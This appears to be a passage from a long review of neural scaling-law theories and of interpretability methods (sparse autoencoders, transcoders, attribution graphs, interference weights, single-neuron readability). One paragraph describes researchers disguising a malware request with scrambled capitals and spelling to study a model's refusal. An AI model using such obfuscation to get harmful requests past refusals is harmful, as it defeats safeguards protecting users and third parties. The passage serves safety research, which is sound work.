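where τ is training time, m is the width of the residual stream, ℓ is the number of layers and L₀ is the floor. The formula should hold for large, well-trained models. Liu and Gore call it a hypothesis and accept that it needs more verification.

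### Three mechanisms

The exponent of 1/3 for training time has the most detailed derivation, which Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) give in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. When the standard deviation of the scores, s, is large, nearly all the probability goes to one or a few tokens. Text is often predictable enough to require this, so training has to increase s.

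Once s is large, most of the remaining loss comes from cases in which the two best candidates have nearly equal scores. The share of such cases shrinks in proportion to 1/s, and so does the loss. The slope of the loss, which drives training, shrinks as 1/s². Hence

ds/dτ ∝ 1/s², so s³ ∝ τ, and L ∝ 1/s ∝ τ^(−1/3)

Here τ counts training steps, each weighted by its learning rate. Halving this part of the loss takes eight times as much training. The data affect the constants, but the exponent follows from just a softmax, the standard loss function and sharply peaked targets.

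The derivation assumes a one-layer network whose weights already point in the right direction and only have to grow. In experiments, Liu and colleagues also found the same exponent with power-law data, with additional layers, and in a network that classifies handwritten digits. Fits that left the exponent free gave values between 0.31 and 0.37 for four models in Pythia, a family of eight open language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

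The agreement is good but does not entirely confirm the mechanism. In the Pythia models, s stops growing partway through training, while the loss keeps falling at the same rate. Liu and colleagues attribute the later improvement to weights changing direction, which their solvable model doesn't cover. The derivation also applies only while s is well above about 4.6 and well below the spread of the ideal scores, which they estimate is at least 6.9 for text. If the true spread is close to 6.9, the derivation applies only to a very narrow range of s.

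The width term comes from superposition, the packing of more features than dimensions into overlapping directions. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied it in a toy network that must compress up to 10,240 features into a much narrower layer and then recover them. When they discouraged superposition, the network represented only the most common features, and its loss was proportional to the total frequency of the rest. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^a, with a greater than 1, the loss falls with width m as 1/m^(a−1), so the data determine the exponent in this case.

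When Liu, Liu and Gore encouraged superposition, the network represented every feature, and the loss came from overlaps between features. The squared overlap of two random directions in m dimensions averages 1/m, so doubling the width halves the interference. The loss fell as 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies, but when a is greater than about 1.5, the exponent becomes 2(a − 1) and depends on the data again. They observed this rule in their simulations but did not derive the transition.

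They then treated tokens as features and compared the toy network with four families of language models. Token frequencies have *a* close to 1, well inside the range where the width exponent should be 1. The fitted width exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04, which is close to the prediction but more than two standard errors below it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that these measurements concern the language-model head, the last matrix of weights before the softmax. The measurements don't show what limits the loss in the rest of the network.

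The depth term depends on how the layers divide the computation. If they make small, similar corrections with independent errors, averaging over ℓ layers reduces the squared error as 1/ℓ. If they instead approximate a smooth process in ever finer steps, the squared error falls as 1/ℓ³ in the toy calculation. Liu and Gore think the evidence favours averaging.

The width and depth terms together may explain why Kaplan and colleagues found that shape hardly matters. A transformer of width m and depth ℓ has about 12m²ℓ parameters. For a fixed number of parameters N, the formula gives a best ratio of width to depth, which Liu and Gore estimate as 64 for the Chinchilla models. Halving or doubling that ratio raises the part of the loss due to limited size by only 5 or 6 per cent. Shape does affect the loss, but the models Kaplan and colleagues tested were probably close enough to the best ratio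 that the effect was small. If larger models keep the best ratio, m and ℓ both grow as N^(1/3), and the part of the loss due to limited size falls as N^(−1/3).

The formula fits the Pythia, Chinchilla and Farseer models reasonably well, but the Pythia fit for width and depth has only six models and three adjustable numbers. In the Farseer family, width is always proportional to depth, so nobody can separate their effects. Liu and Gore fixed the exponents in advance for most of these fits, so a good fit shows that those exponents are possible, but others might fit about as well.

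### What would separate the two views

Suppose two designs have the same floor and the same coefficient, but their exponents are 0.10 and 0.08. To match a network of the better design with N parameters, the weaker design needs N′ parameters, where

N′^0.08 = N^0.10, so N′ = N^1.25

It needs about 32 times as many parameters to match a million-parameter model and about 178 times as many to match a billion-parameter one, and the ratio keeps growing with model size.

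If both exponents are 0.10 and the weaker design has a coefficient 20 per cent larger, it needs 1.2^10, or about 6.2, times as many parameters to match the stronger one at every size. Architecture therefore still matters to engineers when the exponent is shared, but they can measure a design's advantage on small models and expect it to persist on large ones.

The test requires a wide range of sizes. In the first example, a tenfold increase in parameters changes the ratio of the two designs' losses above the floor by less than 5 per cent, and careless tuning could easily produce a change that small. Each design also needs its best shape and amount of data. Otherwise the ranking of two designs with the same exponents could reverse as size increases, because one is limited by width and the other by training time.

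### Evidence that architecture changes the slope

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained transformers and LSTMs of various sizes, tuned the learning rate separately for each family, and measured how the loss above the floor fell with computing power. The exponent was 0.093 for a modern transformer and 0.067 for an LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to come within 3.4 of the floor, and 29 times as much to come within 2.5.

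Changes within the transformer family had much less effect. Gundlach and colleagues replaced four modern components with older ones, including the activation function and the way the network encodes token positions. The exponent changed only from 0.093 to 0.089. Switching between the optimisers Adam and SGD also made little difference to it. These results support universality among transformers but not across all architectures.

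The argument for the 1/3 exponent should apply to LSTMs too, because they also end in a softmax and learn the same peaked distributions. That weakens one possible reply from Liu and Gore, that LSTMs belong to another of the several classes their hypothesis allows. Limited depth is another possible explanation, since with only one layer, the LSTMs in the main comparison could not reduce a loss due to limited depth. But Gundlach and colleagues also tried two-layer LSTMs, which did worse at every size and had a lower exponent. This counts against limited depth as the explanation, though two-layer LSTMs may simply be harder to train.

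The transformer result is also awkward for the hypothesis. Liu and Gore's formula predicts that, when model size and data are optimally balanced, the loss above its floor falls as a power of compute with an exponent of 1/6, or about 0.167. Gundlach and colleagues measured 0.093, but their transformers had fewer than 30 million parameters, and Liu and Gore claim only that the formula holds for large models. The Chinchilla exponent of 0.154 is closer. Still, if small models are exempt, the hypothesis needs an independent way to tell when a model is large enough. Otherwise, its defenders could dismiss any unfavourable measurement as too early or too small.

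The LSTM result also has weaknesses. Few people have studied how to scale LSTMs, and better settings might improve their slope. The extrapolations are also sensitive to small changes in the exponents. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that improved algorithms made training 3,360 times as efficient at the scale of 2023 models. That estimate ranges from 485 to 35,860 times if the gap between the two exponents changes by 25 per cent in either direction and the measured loss at the smallest scale stays fixed.

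Other results point the same way. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) notes that LSTMs and convolutional networks can be more efficient than transformers at small scales. If the floors are equal and each design is at its best, curves with the same exponent cannot cross, so a confirmed crossing would show that the exponents differ. In *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026) built recurrent networks that let them adjust each neuron's complexity separately from the number of neurons. On character-by-character prediction of Wikipedia text, the networks improved faster with size if each neuron's connections increased in proportion to the number of neurons, and more slowly if the neurons combined their inputs in a simpler way.

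The prediction that large transformers should keep a constant ratio of width to depth also has problems. It implies that the best depth grows as N^(1/3). Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, trained transformers in 152 configurations between 0.3 and 50 million parameters and found that the best depth grew as N^0.46. Over that range, the best ratio of width to depth would fall by a factor of about 2.6. These models are again small, but the trend is what we would expect if the width and depth terms had different exponents.

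Each curve may not even have a single exponent. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) fits a formula whose slope can change at several breaks, and this formula extrapolates considerably better than simpler ones across a varied set of tasks. It has many adjustable constants and no proposed mechanism, but its success suggests that a slope measured over one range may not continue into the next.

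### Exponents that come from the data

The more common theory attributes power laws in the loss to power laws in the data. Marcus Hutter's *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) contains one of the simplest versions. In it, a learner memorises items and makes errors only on those it has never seen, and the i-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/i^(1+a). After n examples, the learner has probably seen the items with frequencies above about 1/n, which are roughly the first n^(1/(1+a)) items. The remaining items have a total frequency proportional to n^(−a/(1+a)), so the error falls with that exponent. When a is 1, a hundred times as much data reduces the error tenfold.

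This theory easily explains why Hestness and colleagues found different exponents in different domains, whereas under the universality hypothesis the differences must come from something like the scoring method or insufficient training. Data-based theories can also predict exponents for language. Liu and Gore cite Cagnetta and colleagues (2026), who calculated a data exponent of 0.14 to 0.19 from the statistics of text. This matches the exponent early in training, but the exponent later in training is closer to 1/3. Liu and Gore suggest that both theories may be right, with the data setting the exponent while the model's predictions are still vague and the softmax setting it once they become sharp. This is plausible, and experimenters could test it by changing the statistics of the training text and checking whether only the early slope changes.

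### When a toy model explains

Hutter admits that his model is totally unrealistic for deep learning, but believes it captures a true reason for scaling laws. Liu and Gore also rely on simple models, a one-layer network and a toy network with a single bottleneck. It is unclear whether such models can explain how a transformer behaves.

In *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014), the philosophers Robert Batterman and Collin Rice discuss an equally unrealistic model of a fluid, the lattice gas. Identical particles hop between the points of a hexagonal grid. When they meet, they change direction according to simple rules that conserve the number of particles and their total momentum. Real molecules behave nothing like this. Yet averaged over many particles, the lattice gas flows through a channel as a real fluid does, fastest in the middle and slowest at the walls, with a parabolic speed profile.

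The lattice gas shares the relevant features with real fluids. Its interactions are local and conserve momentum, and its grid is symmetric enough. Batterman and Rice argue that listing these features isn't enough to explain the flow. One also has to explain why they are necessary for the behaviour and why all the differences between the model and the fluid are irrelevant. Renormalisation and related methods do this by showing that a whole class of systems, including the model and the fluid, behaves the same way at large scales.

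Marc Lange (2015) objects in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"* that sharing a class or a set of features with a model does not by itself explain anything. Water and the lattice gas belong to the same class, so if membership were enough, the flow of water would explain the flow of the lattice gas, which seems backwards. Batterman and Rice could answer that both flow as they do because their interactions are local and conserve momentum. But then the common features explain the flow, and Batterman and Rice's account may become the one they reject.

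Lange's objection seems right about the toy models of scaling. A one-layer network and Pythia both have an exponent near 1/3, but this similarity doesn't explain why either has it. If there is an explanation, it is that both have a softmax and peaked targets, which produce the exponent whatever the rest of the network does. Batterman and Rice are still right that someone has to show that the rest of the network, which includes nearly everything that distinguishes one architecture from another, doesn't affect the exponent.

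Researchers have derived some of this and only observed the rest. For the one-layer network with correctly aligned weights, the calculation shows that most details of the data change only the constants. For superposition, geometry sets a minimum for the largest overlap among many directions in m dimensions, however the network arranges them. Neither result covers a complete transformer. Liu and colleagues list extending their derivation to more layers as a next step, and Liu, Liu and Gore acknowledge that they haven't rigorously solved their toy network. Nobody has coarse-grained two different architectures and shown that they approach the same fixed point, as physicists can for a liquid and a magnet. The evidence that architecture doesn't matter is still observational and comes mostly from transformers that resemble one another.

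### What the loss can reveal about the inside

Even a proof that architecture doesn't affect the exponents would apply only to the average loss. Two models with the same loss could distribute their errors differently, with one better at French and the other at computer code. Liu, Liu and Gore suggest that models with equal loss but different amounts of superposition may differ in how well they reason or respond to further training.

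A universal law would also provide little information about mechanisms. A physicist can learn about dimension and symmetry from a liquid's critical exponent, but almost nothing about its molecules. Similarly, if scaling exponents were universal, many different sets of features and circuits would be compatible with the same exponents.

Scaling laws may not even identify the general mechanism behind them. A loss proportional to 1/m fits the superposition theory, but it can also arise if many parts of a network do the same job with independent errors that average out. Liu, Liu and Gore think this alternative mainly applies to networks with more capacity than their task requires, which probably excludes most language models, but the exponent alone is not enough to tell the two explanations apart. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* proposes a more direct test, which is to change the width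 or the statistics of the features and check whether interference predicts how the loss changes. This would require measuring the features and their overlaps inside the network.

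## Features in superposition and the interference between them

Anyone who wants to measure interference inside a network needs to know which features it represents and how their directions overlap. The usual account of the overlap comes from the AI company Anthropic, where Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a small network to squeeze n features into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and then recover them. Each feature i has a direction W_i. The network adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its strength, and calls the sum h. It then estimates the strength of feature i as

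ReLU(W_i · h + b_i)

where b_i is an adjustable constant. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the m most important and ignored the rest. When they were rarely active, it stored more than m of them in superposition. Elhage and colleagues explain this as a balance between the benefit of representing one more feature and the interference that the feature causes. Without the ReLU, an extra feature is never worth the interference. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, have since confirmed some of these findings mathematically, with bounds on the error that are tight when features are very rare.

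### Three features in two dimensions

For three equally important and equally rare features in two dimensions, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with the three directions 120 degrees apart. If each has length 1, the dot product of any two is cos 120° = −0.5.

If the constants b_i are zero and only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so the recovery is perfect. If the first two features are both active at strength 1, each of their readings is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, half the true strength. If all three are active at strength 1, their directions cancel and every reading is zero. But if each feature is active one per cent of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active together in only about 3 inputs out of 10,000.

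Larger networks have much more room for features. The squared overlap of two random directions in d dimensions averages 1/d, so k other features active at strength 1 add noise with a variance of k/d and a typical size of √(k/d). With 40 other active features in 4,000 dimensions, the noise is typically √0.01, or 0.1.

The noise depends mainly on how many features are active at once, and hardly at all on how many the network can represent. But representing more features does make false readings more likely. With noise of 0.1 and a million inactive features, a threshold of 0.3 would let through about 1,350 false readings per input. A threshold of 0.5 would let through fewer than one on average, and a feature active at strength 1 would still exceed it easily.

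The square-root estimate assumes that features are unrelated. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that when features tend to occur together, a network can arrange them so that interference strengthens the correct reading instead of adding error. Suppose two features are always active together and their directions lie 60 degrees apart. If each direction has a squared length of 2/3, each feature gets 2/3 of its reading from itself and 1/3 from its partner, which adds up to exactly 1.

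### Which description has to be closed

Interference doesn't by itself prevent a list of features from being a closed level. Suppose that a network's activations x are exactly the sum of feature directions d_i multiplied by strengths f_i. A later unit that computes a weighted sum w · x then receives

w · x = Σ_i f_i (w · d_i)

The feature strengths and the products w · d_i determine everything that later layers receive, so knowing the individual neurons would add nothing. The products include the effects of overlap, so this description also predicts the mistakes that interference causes.

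A description that includes every feature and every link between them may be longer than a description of the original network. Researchers usually want to report a small circuit, with a few features and the main links between them. That circuit is closed only if the discarded links don't matter, and links that are negligible individually can still matter together. A thousand discarded links that each contribute 0.01 typically add up to about 0.3 in magnitude if their signs are random, and to 10 if they all have the same sign.

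We need to test separately whether features can replace the activations and whether most of the links between features can be removed.

### Replacing activations with features

Researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the activations of the first. Its encoder assigns a strength to every entry in a large dictionary, and its decoder multiplies each entry's direction by its strength and adds up the results. Training minimises

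squared reconstruction error + λ × sum of the strengths

The second term penalises the use of many entries, so only a few are active for any input. A larger λ gives a sparser description and a worse reconstruction.

The obvious test of closure is to feed the reconstruction to the rest of the network and measure how much worse the network predicts. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) did this in *Towards Monosemanticity* for a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. A dictionary of 4,096 features recovered 79 per cent of the improvement in loss that the neurons provide over switching them all off, and a dictionary of 131,072 features recovered 94.5 per cent. Bricken and colleagues advise caution with these figures because they expect a long tail of rare features to account for the remainder.

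A sparse autoencoder describes a network's state, but describing a circuit also requires laws that connect one state to the next. Each feature typically combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so one feature's effect on another across a layer of neurons varies with the input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, get around this problem with transcoders. A transcoder replaces a layer's computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder only re-describes the result. It reads the layer's input and predicts its output, using a wider layer in which few units are active at a time.

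In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues replaced all the neurons in an 18-layer language model with 10 million transcoder features. The new model's most likely next token matched the original's on about half of the test prompts. The test was demanding because it left out prompts on which the original was wrong or very confident. Errors in early layers also carry through to later ones. The features reconstructed the outputs of the neuron layers with an average error of about 11.5 per cent. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model, the error was 21.7 per cent with 30 million features.

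### What the error terms carry

To explain a particular output, Ameisen and colleagues restore the exact match with the original model on a single prompt. They calculate what the reconstruction misses at each layer and token, add it back as an error term, and fix attention at the pattern the original model computed. This gives an attribution graph, whose nodes are tokens, features, error terms and possible outputs. The links show how much each node contributes to the next.

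The graph's output is exactly right only because of the error terms, so its accuracy is not evidence that the features are closed. An error term affects other nodes but has no causes within the graph, so an explanation cannot be traced back past one.

In one representative graph, whose features could write to all later layers, features and tokens supplied 80 per cent of the input to the important nodes, but only 61 per cent of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt. With transcoders that each covered a single layer, the figures were 78 and 37 per cent. The traceable share fell much more than the input share because single-layer transcoders produce longer chains, and the unexplained parts compound. If every step leaves a fifth of its input unexplained, 64 per cent is traceable after two steps and 41 per cent after four.

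The error terms also matter more for some inputs than for others. Ameisen and colleagues disguised a request for malware with scrambled capitals and spelling, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused it. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal. A feature description that works on ordinary text may fail on the inputs that a safety researcher wants to understand.

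Good reconstruction also does not guarantee the right response to an intervention. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the original model and the feature-based one, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (identical directions would give 1). The discrepancies grew considerably in later layers. Larger dictionaries reconstructed the activations better but did slightly worse on this test.

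Because attention is fixed, the graphs also can't show why one token attends to another. For a text about "Aunt Sally" that ends with "Aunt", the graph for the next word shows only that "Sally" came earlier and leaves out the comparison between the two occurrences of "Aunt". Neuronpedia, an online platform for exploring features, now supports replacement models by the group OpenMOSS that also include features for attention.

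### 331 million links in a tiny network

Even perfect features would not settle the second question. Features in different layers interact through the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are features. The virtual weight between two features is the overlap between the direction the first writes to and the direction the second reads from. With so few dimensions, nearly every pair has some overlap, whether or not the link is useful.

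Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, consider two ways to define interference weights. One compares each virtual weight with the value it would have in an ideal, larger network without superposition. The other depends on whether removing the weight makes the loss worse. They suspect that interference weights are the main obstacle to reading a network's circuits for all inputs at once. Attribution graphs largely avoid the problem because each graph covers a single prompt and contains only the features active on it.

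*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) applies the second definition to a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. Its vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, and its residual stream holds 256 numbers. The tables that convert tokens to directions and back contain about 2.1 million parameters in total, but there are 16.8 million (4,096 × 4,096) direct links from input tokens to output tokens. Training can't set that many links independently with 2.1 million parameters, so some links end up with values that serve no purpose.

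Turner and colleagues replaced the network's 1,024 neurons with a transcoder of 4,096 features and wrote out every link. The network has 5,120 inputs (4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions in the text) and four attention heads.

| Links | Calculation | Millions |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to output tokens | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 |
| Inputs to features | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 |
| Features to output tokens | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 |
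| Inputs to output tokens, through attention | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 |
| Inputs to features, through attention | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 |
| Pairs of inputs, for attention scores | 4 × 5,120 × 5,120 | 104.9 |

The total is about 331 million, more than a hundred times the number of parameters. With an error term for the transcoder, this expanded model reproduces the original exactly.

Turner and colleagues gave the virtual weights two scores. A weight's effectiveness is how much the output probabilities change without it. Its helpfulness is how much the average loss rises without it, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. For a weight w that leads to an output token,

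effectiveness ≈ ½ w² × average of s² p(1 − p)

where s is the activity of the source and p is the probability that the whole network gives to the token. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect. With s = 1, a weight of 5 that leads to a token with a probability of one in a hundred million scores about 0.0000001. A weight of 1 that leads to a token with a probability of 0.2 scores 0.08.

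The study's main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, where the last token, "E", follows "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" to any output token leads to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so this weight can only do harm. Other paths through the network lower the score of "utions" so much that the weight is about a thousand times less effective than the best ones from "IN". When Turner and colleagues ranked the weights by effectiveness instead of size, "utions" dropped out of the top ranks and "E" rose to second.

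Large weights can correctly show what a feature responds to. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights connect it to pieces of Chinese characters. For a feature that responds to line breaks, the largest positive inputs come from positions in the text. The positions also reach this feature through attention, with nearly the opposite effect, so the two contributions add up to roughly a constant. Looking at only one of these paths could wrongly suggest that the feature tracks position.

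### How much can be thrown away

Turner and colleagues then removed weights, starting with the least effective. Removing 70 per cent raised the loss by about 0.01 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms), which lowers the probability of the correct token by about 1 per cent on average. Removing 85 per cent raised it by just under 0.1 nats. A great deal of detail is therefore irrelevant to this network's average loss, and the experiment measures the error from leaving it out, which any claim of closure should include.

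But the experiment didn't produce a small circuit. The model performed much worse when only 1 per cent of the virtual weights remained, which is still roughly as many weights as the network has parameters.

There is also no obvious cutoff, because the effectiveness of the links from "IN" to the output tokens varies by ten orders of magnitude without a clear gap between effective and ineffective ones. Across the whole network, the most effective weights are nearly all helpful, but those in the middle range are a mix of helpful and harmful. Without a gap like the one in a gas, the researcher has to choose a cutoff and accept the resulting error.

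There are also many helpful weights. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6 per cent were helpful on average, and tens of per cent were still helpful after allowing for statistical uncertainty. That implies tens of millions of helpful weights, though the network has only 2.9 million parameters. Many of them do very little, but it still takes about 8 million, or 2.43 per cent of all the weights, to account for 90 per cent of the total helpfulness, and about 45 million to account for 99 per cent.

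In the sample, the harm from interference added up to only about a thirteenth of the help from useful weights. Even if researchers could remove every harmful weight, they would still have far too many useful ones to read.

These results come from one very small network, and the scores leave out the transcoder's error term and concern average loss on ordinary text. The link from "IN" to "utions" has little effect because other paths outweigh it, but an unusual input might change that. Olah and colleagues mention the hypothesis that interference weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. They think alignment researchers can probably mostly ignore these weights, but they are not fully convinced.

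Some evidence suggests that the useful links are more than an accident of one training run. Bricken and colleagues compared two transformers with different random starts and found a feature for Arabic script in both. The two versions were active on nearly the same text (correlation 0.91), but their weights to the output tokens correlated at only 0.23. Most of the disagreement was over tokens that the feature barely affected. Olah and colleagues found the same pattern in toy networks, where the useful weights agreed between training runs and the interference mostly did not.

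### Dictionary size as resolution

Researchers choose the dictionary's size, and the features change with it. In a dictionary of 512 features, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. A dictionary of 4,096 had three, one each for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text, and one of 16,384 had many more, a pattern they call feature splitting.

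The finer features can reflect real differences in what the network does. For example, the base64 feature for digits lowers the predicted probability that another digit comes next, which is correct because two digits in a row would normally form a single token.

But splitting can also come from the sparsity penalty. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with one entry for each colour and each shape, six in all, can describe a blue square as "blue" plus "square". If the two directions are perpendicular and each has strength 1, the penalty is 2λ. A single "blue square" entry along their sum needs a strength of √2 and gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of only 1.41λ. A larger dictionary can therefore reduce its penalty by using nine combined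 entries, even though the network represents colour and shape separately.

Leask and colleagues found that small sparse autoencoder dictionaries are incomplete and that the entries of large ones are often not basic units. They studied GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries, and moved entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some entries improved the reconstruction of the model's activations, so the smaller dictionaries had missed something. Others mostly repeated what the smaller dictionaries already contained, in a sparser form. The researchers also trained another sparse autoencoder on the dictionary entries themselves, which split an "Einstein" entry into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

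*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) gives a reason to doubt Bricken and colleagues' conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealised set of true features. Dorrell proves that in an optimal dictionary, no feature is active only when some other feature is. "Base64" and "digits in base64" therefore can't both be entries, even if the network uses both. As the dictionary grows, it keeps dividing the data until every distinct direction in the activations has its own entry, and it then does little more than list the data.

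A dictionary's structure and training objective matter as well as its size. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proposes dictionaries that keep general and specific features side by side, to stop larger dictionaries from losing or damaging the general ones. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports less feature splitting when dictionaries are trained to preserve the network's output instead of its activations.

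Dictionary size thus determines how fine-grained the description is. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". No single feature was active on all twelve, and the features became more specific as the dictionary grew, so they had to group features by hand to describe the general behaviour. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the size that suits the task. The right set of features would then depend on the question, which is hard to reconcile with a privileged level of description. One could instead choose the dictionary that compresses the activations best.

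### What a better basis would have to do

Turner and colleagues have a good reply to this: they may have described their network in the wrong variables. A computation that needs many links in one basis can need very few in another. Suppose that any of 2,000 tokens can end a word, any of 2,000 others can begin one, and the network has learned only that beginnings follow endings. Linking each ending token directly to each beginning token takes four million links. With one variable for "a word has ended" and another for "a word begins", it takes 4,001, one for each token and one between the variables.

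They would count it as success to find a better basis, in which the vast majority of weights are ineffective or harmful and removing them leaves a small helpful set. In this network, that would mean keeping nearly all the helpfulness with far fewer than 45 million links. The error term would also have to stay small, because otherwise the missing links might have moved into it.

One approach is to train for few links between features from the start. The post *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* describes transcoders in which two features are either linked or not, so nobody needs to choose a threshold afterwards. But training for sparsity may change the mechanism as well as simplify the description. Turner and colleagues cite work by Drori, who trained networks with sparse weights and found that the small, readable circuits he extracted could misrepresent the networks. A new basis would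 therefore also have to predict the effects of interventions.

The better basis might not consist of learned features. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a language model's neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders. Some researchers now think that superposition was misdiagnosed.

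## The dispute over single neurons in language models

If researchers were wrong to infer superposition, they may not need learned features, because the network's own neurons would already be readable. The architecture gives some reason to hope that they are.

### A privileged basis

Many coordinate systems can describe a network's activations. A privileged basis is a set of coordinates that the architecture singles out, and the residual stream doesn't have one. Rotating the stream's coordinates, and adjusting every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, would leave the network's outputs unchanged, so no individual coordinate in the stream has special standing.

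Neurons are special because each one applies a nonlinear function to its own sum. Suppose two neurons with ReLUs receive the sums 1 and −1. They output 1 and 0. If an engineer first rotates the pair of sums by 45 degrees, they become √2 and 0, which the ReLUs leave unchanged. Rotating back then gives 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, and no adjustment to the surrounding matrices can undo this change for all inputs.

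Earlier studies had compared learned features with the coordinates of a layer's output, which is the sum of what all its neurons add to the stream. Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activations instead and found circuits about 100 times smaller for the same task.

A privileged basis does not by itself make neurons a privileged level of description. The nonlinearity that privileges the basis is already present before training, when the network's weights are random and its neurons represent nothing in particular. In the lazy regime of very wide networks, the hidden neurons hardly change even during training. The nonlinearity may make training more likely to align useful variables with single neurons, but only measurement can show whether this happened and whether neurons are then better predictors than other variables.

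Most recent language models use gated neurons. A gated neuron computes two weighted sums, g and u, and its activation is σ(g)u, where σ(g) is close to zero when g is strongly negative. Since u can be positive or negative, an active neuron either adds its fixed list of numbers to the stream or subtracts it. Researchers call the two signs the neuron's poles and often describe each separately. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) shows that at high activations each pole responds to roughly one direction in the stream, either the sum or the difference of the neuron's two lists of input weights.

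### Why researchers left neurons and why some returned

Researchers turned away from neurons around 2023 because many neurons responded to unrelated inputs, and superposition seemed to explain why. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls that Bricken and colleagues gave the median neuron 0 points out of 14 for interpretability, and that a project at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of neurons by its most generous measure.

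Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, published this essay in October 2026. It set off a wide debate, and several technical studies of neurons followed within weeks.

People in this debate often misunderstand one another because they use "interpretable" for three different properties. First, a neuron may have a short description that fits its activity. Second, a network may need only a few of its neurons at a time. Third, the descriptions of the neurons may be enough to predict what the network does. The described neurons form a closed level only if the third property holds, and a network could have the first two without it.

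### What a neuron's description covers

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job and about 7 per cent have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. Cammarata acknowledges that the figures depend on what counts as one job and on how far one looks into weak activations, and he puts little weight on the exact number. For example, one neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic, and more weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines of the period.

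Cammarata thinks most of the remaining mixtures come from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron branches out during training from what it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and then also "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". This history explains why the inputs share a neuron. But predicting the neuron's activity requires knowing all of them, so a neuron with a single origin can still need a description with several parts.

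The essay also revisits the best-known evidence for superposition, which came from InceptionV1, an early image classifier. One of its neurons responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detected a V shape common to both. In another example, a car detector fed into a set of dog neurons. Cammarata and Chris Olah, who found this circuit in 2019, took it to mean that the network was storing "car" in a combination of unrelated neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads the combination, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

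One could probably find a shared shape for almost any pair of objects by searching long enough. The same essay reports a more persuasive experiment, in which Cammarata retrained the classifier with later architectural improvements but kept its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, while 99 to 100 per cent were in the new version. If the original had mixed concepts because it had too few neurons, the new version should have mixed them too.

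*Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Potts's criticism was reasonable in October, when the evidence on language models consisted mainly of informal audits, but the November studies contain more measurements.

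Shone and Dunlap (2026) show in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that some neurons no longer appear to mix unrelated concepts when researchers describe what the neurons write instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the Gospels. In both cases it adds "John", once for the program John the Ripper and once for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the neuron's inputs does not mention John.

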